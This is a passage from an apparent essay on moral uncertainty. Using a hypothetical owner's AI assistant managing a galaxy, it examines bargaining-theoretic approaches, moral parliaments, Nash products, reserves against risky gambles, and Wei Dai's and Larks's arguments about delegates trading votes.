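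*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) lists several possible assumptions about what happens if the delegates don't agree, and finds none clearly best. If the assistant would settle a disagreement by tossing a coin for control of the whole galaxy, the linear delegate would expect 1.25 galaxies from the toss and the bounded delegate 0.875 of its maximum value. Both would therefore prefer any reserve between three star systems and half the galaxy to the coin toss. The Nash product is highest with a reserve of about 447,000 star systems, less than one 200,000th of the galaxy.

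Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of the Nash product raises each delegate's gain to the power of the credence in that delegate's view. If failure to agree means that each delegate gets the other's favourite option, equal credences again give a reserve of about 447,000 star systems. The reserve is about 45,000 if Ruth has 1% credence in the ceiling and about 4.4 million if she has 99%. Even 4.4 million star systems are a tiny part of the galaxy, so the assistant doesn't need to know Ruth's credences precisely.

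In the market version, the delegates may not reach this deal. The bounded delegate owns half the galaxy, and if it kept only 1,000 star systems and the bet lost, it would lose a thousandth of the maximum value. It therefore needs something in return, such as better protection for the stars it keeps, as real owners with low ceilings might. If the linear delegate has nothing to offer, half the galaxy stays out of the gamble. This seems a poor result for a single person, who could move the surplus from one purpose to another.

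Bargaining could also discourage Ruth from thinking further. If more thought might lower her credence in the ceiling, the bounded delegate has a reason to block it, because the delegate could lose its reserve and would gain almost nothing from more influence. The assistant can remove that reason by securing the reserve first and promising to keep it whatever Ruth concludes.

### When a reserve doesn't help

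The opening gamble as originally offered is all or nothing, so Ruth can't set anything aside. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that when there are only two options and each delegate's fallback is the one it prefers less, maximizing the Nash product gives a lottery in which each view's chance of winning equals its credence. With credences of 50%, Ruth's assistant would toss a coin to decide whether to bet the galaxy. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about such lotteries, which one of them finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive. They also offer a rule that doesn't involve chance, which is to do whatever the lottery would most probably choose. This rule permits either answer at 50%, but with 51% credence in linear value, Ruth would have to bet everything, however bad the bet is on the other view.

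Considering several choices together can bring the reserve back. Suppose Ruth also owns a separate cluster of 1,000 star systems, and someone offers her an even chance of tripling or losing it. If the delegates treat the two offers separately, the assistant tosses a coin to decide each one. It then has a one in four chance of staking both holdings, and if the bets are independent, Ruth has a one in 16 chance of ending up with almost nothing. Delegates who consider both offers at once should agree to bet the galaxy and keep the cluster.

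Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object that the answer depends on how many choices someone considers together, and that nobody can consider a whole lifetime of choices at once. They call this the problem of small worlds. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should consider every plan they are able to decide on now. An assistant can compare far more plans than a person, so under that rule it would find more compromises.

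It also matters how quickly the bounded function approaches its ceiling. If the function is *w*/(*w*+*k*), where *k* is the number of star systems needed to get halfway to the ceiling, then guaranteeing 99% of the maximum takes 99*k* star systems. For *k* = 1 million, that is 0.1% of Ruth's galaxy, but for *k* = 1 billion it is 99%, and the delegates conflict. The conflict disappears once *k* is above three galaxies' worth of star systems, because the original gamble is then worth taking on both views. For humanity as a whole, someone who thinks it takes a billion galaxies to get halfway to the ceiling would need 99 billion to guarantee 99%, about five times as many as the affectable universe contains.

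A reserve of good things also can't make up for a gamble that risks creating great harm. Suppose that if Ruth loses her bet, there is a 1% chance that whoever takes the staked galaxy fills it with misery. On a linear view that weighs good and bad equally, this lowers the gamble's average by only half a percent of a galaxy, and she should still accept. But suppose that on her other view, all the good in the universe can't be worth more than 1, while bad has no limit and each star system of misery counts as −1. The expected value of the misery is then −500 million, which no amount of good could offset. The assistant would have to reduce the chance of misery or refuse the bet.

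Bargaining doesn't handle such risks very well. If each delegate owns half the galaxy, the linear delegate has enormous power over the other just by planning to bet its own half, without making any threat. The other delegate should be willing to give up a quarter of the galaxy or more to stop the bet. Ruth would then avoid the gamble but use at least three-quarters of her galaxy as the linear view recommends, although she has only 50% credence in it.

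A terrible fallback can also let a view with very little credence decide the outcome. Suppose that if the delegates fail to agree, the result scores −1,000 on the bounded view and 0 on the linear one, and that Ruth has only 0.1% credence in linear value. The all-or-nothing gamble scores 0.75 instead of 1 on the bounded view, but that loss is tiny compared with the 1,000 points lost if talks fail, and the gamble raises the linear delegate's gain by half. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula therefore recommends the gamble. They conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than averaging but isn't immune to it.

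They also note that the Nash product does not distinguish between splitting a budget and tossing a coin for all of it. If Ruth were torn between two linear views, one valuing only bliss and the other only wisdom, the Nash product would rank a coin toss for the use of the whole galaxy equal to giving each view half. Few people who want to split their resources would agree with that ranking. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's 2019 draft tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of averaging. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, leaves the question open.

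### Have the linear delegates already sold their votes?

In 2014, Wei Dai pointed out a strange consequence of letting delegates trade. People once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but the best current estimate is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagined a total utilitarian and an egoist making a deal when both thought the two possibilities equally likely. The egoist promises the utilitarian $100,000 if the universe turns out to be vast, and the utilitarian promises the egoist his entire $1 million fortune if it turns out to be small. Both gladly agree, because the egoist stands to gain far more than he risks, and almost everything the utilitarian cares about depends on the universe being vast.

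Delegates in a moral parliament should make the same deal. Suppose that before Ruth learned her share, it was equally likely to be one galaxy or a trillion, and each delegate had a claim to half. The linear delegate offers to give up its half if the share is one galaxy, in return for all but two galaxies if it is a trillion. This raises its average from 250 billion galaxies to almost 500 billion. The bounded delegate also gains, because its average shortfall from the maximum drops from about 10 parts in a trillion to 7.5. Ruth turns out to own one galaxy, so the linear delegate has no say, and the assistant should keep the whole galaxy.

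Dai noticed that he still seemed to care about the resources of a universe this small, and asked whether he should stop. In 2024, Larks extended the argument to people's influence. Theories on which everyone should behave well give each person equal weight, while theories that add up consequences give most weight to the few people with a large impact. If impact follows a typical skewed distribution, the least influential 75% of people might account for only about 38% of it. Delegates for these theories who don't yet know whose decisions they will guide could therefore agree that ordinary people should follow moral rules and leaders should maximise total welfare. By the same reasoning, delegates for theories that add up value would give up influence in finite universes to control infinite ones. Applied to galaxies, this would make small owners cautious and lead the largest owners to value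 resources linearly, even if all of them started with the same doubts.

The most direct objection is that the deal was never made. Dai accepts that either his parliament wasn't active at the time or his delegates weren't clever enough to make it. To honour the deal anyway, he would need a decision theory under which people should keep agreements they would have made before they learned the facts. He mentions one such theory, but says it may be wrong and that nobody knows how to apply it to humans.

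Some people who replied to Dai took the result as a reason to distrust the parliament. He answered that other methods would have the same problem, because a method that forbids trade will sometimes choose one option when another is better under some of the person's theories and worse under none. Another reply was that a person may be unable to keep the bargain. If the universe had turned out to be vast, they would have had to make huge sacrifices for the distant future, and most people can't do that for long without becoming less useful to it. This objection is weaker for an assistant managing a galaxy, because the assistant could carry out such a plan without getting tired.

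A parliament that decides one issue at a time misses trades between early and late decisions, but one that settles everything at the start has to plan for every way the person's credences might change. Nobody has worked out how to do that in practice.

The deal also depends on knowing how large the universe is. Larks expects the delegates to set aside resources for physics research, much as parties to a financial contract pay auditors, because the research determines who gets control. Larks acknowledges that infinite universes may be impossible, or that delegates for theories that give even more weight to scale might outbid the linear delegates in them. In either case, the linear delegates would get much less in exchange for their votes in small universes, and might keep those votes instead.

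People who don't own a galaxy yet can still make a real deal, which avoids the dispute about unsigned ones. Ruth could have told her assistant in advance to be cautious if her share came to a few galaxies and to treat value as linear if it came to a million. Now that she knows she has one galaxy, she can give similar instructions for any later windfall, and her delegates would have to agree on the terms before they know how large it is.
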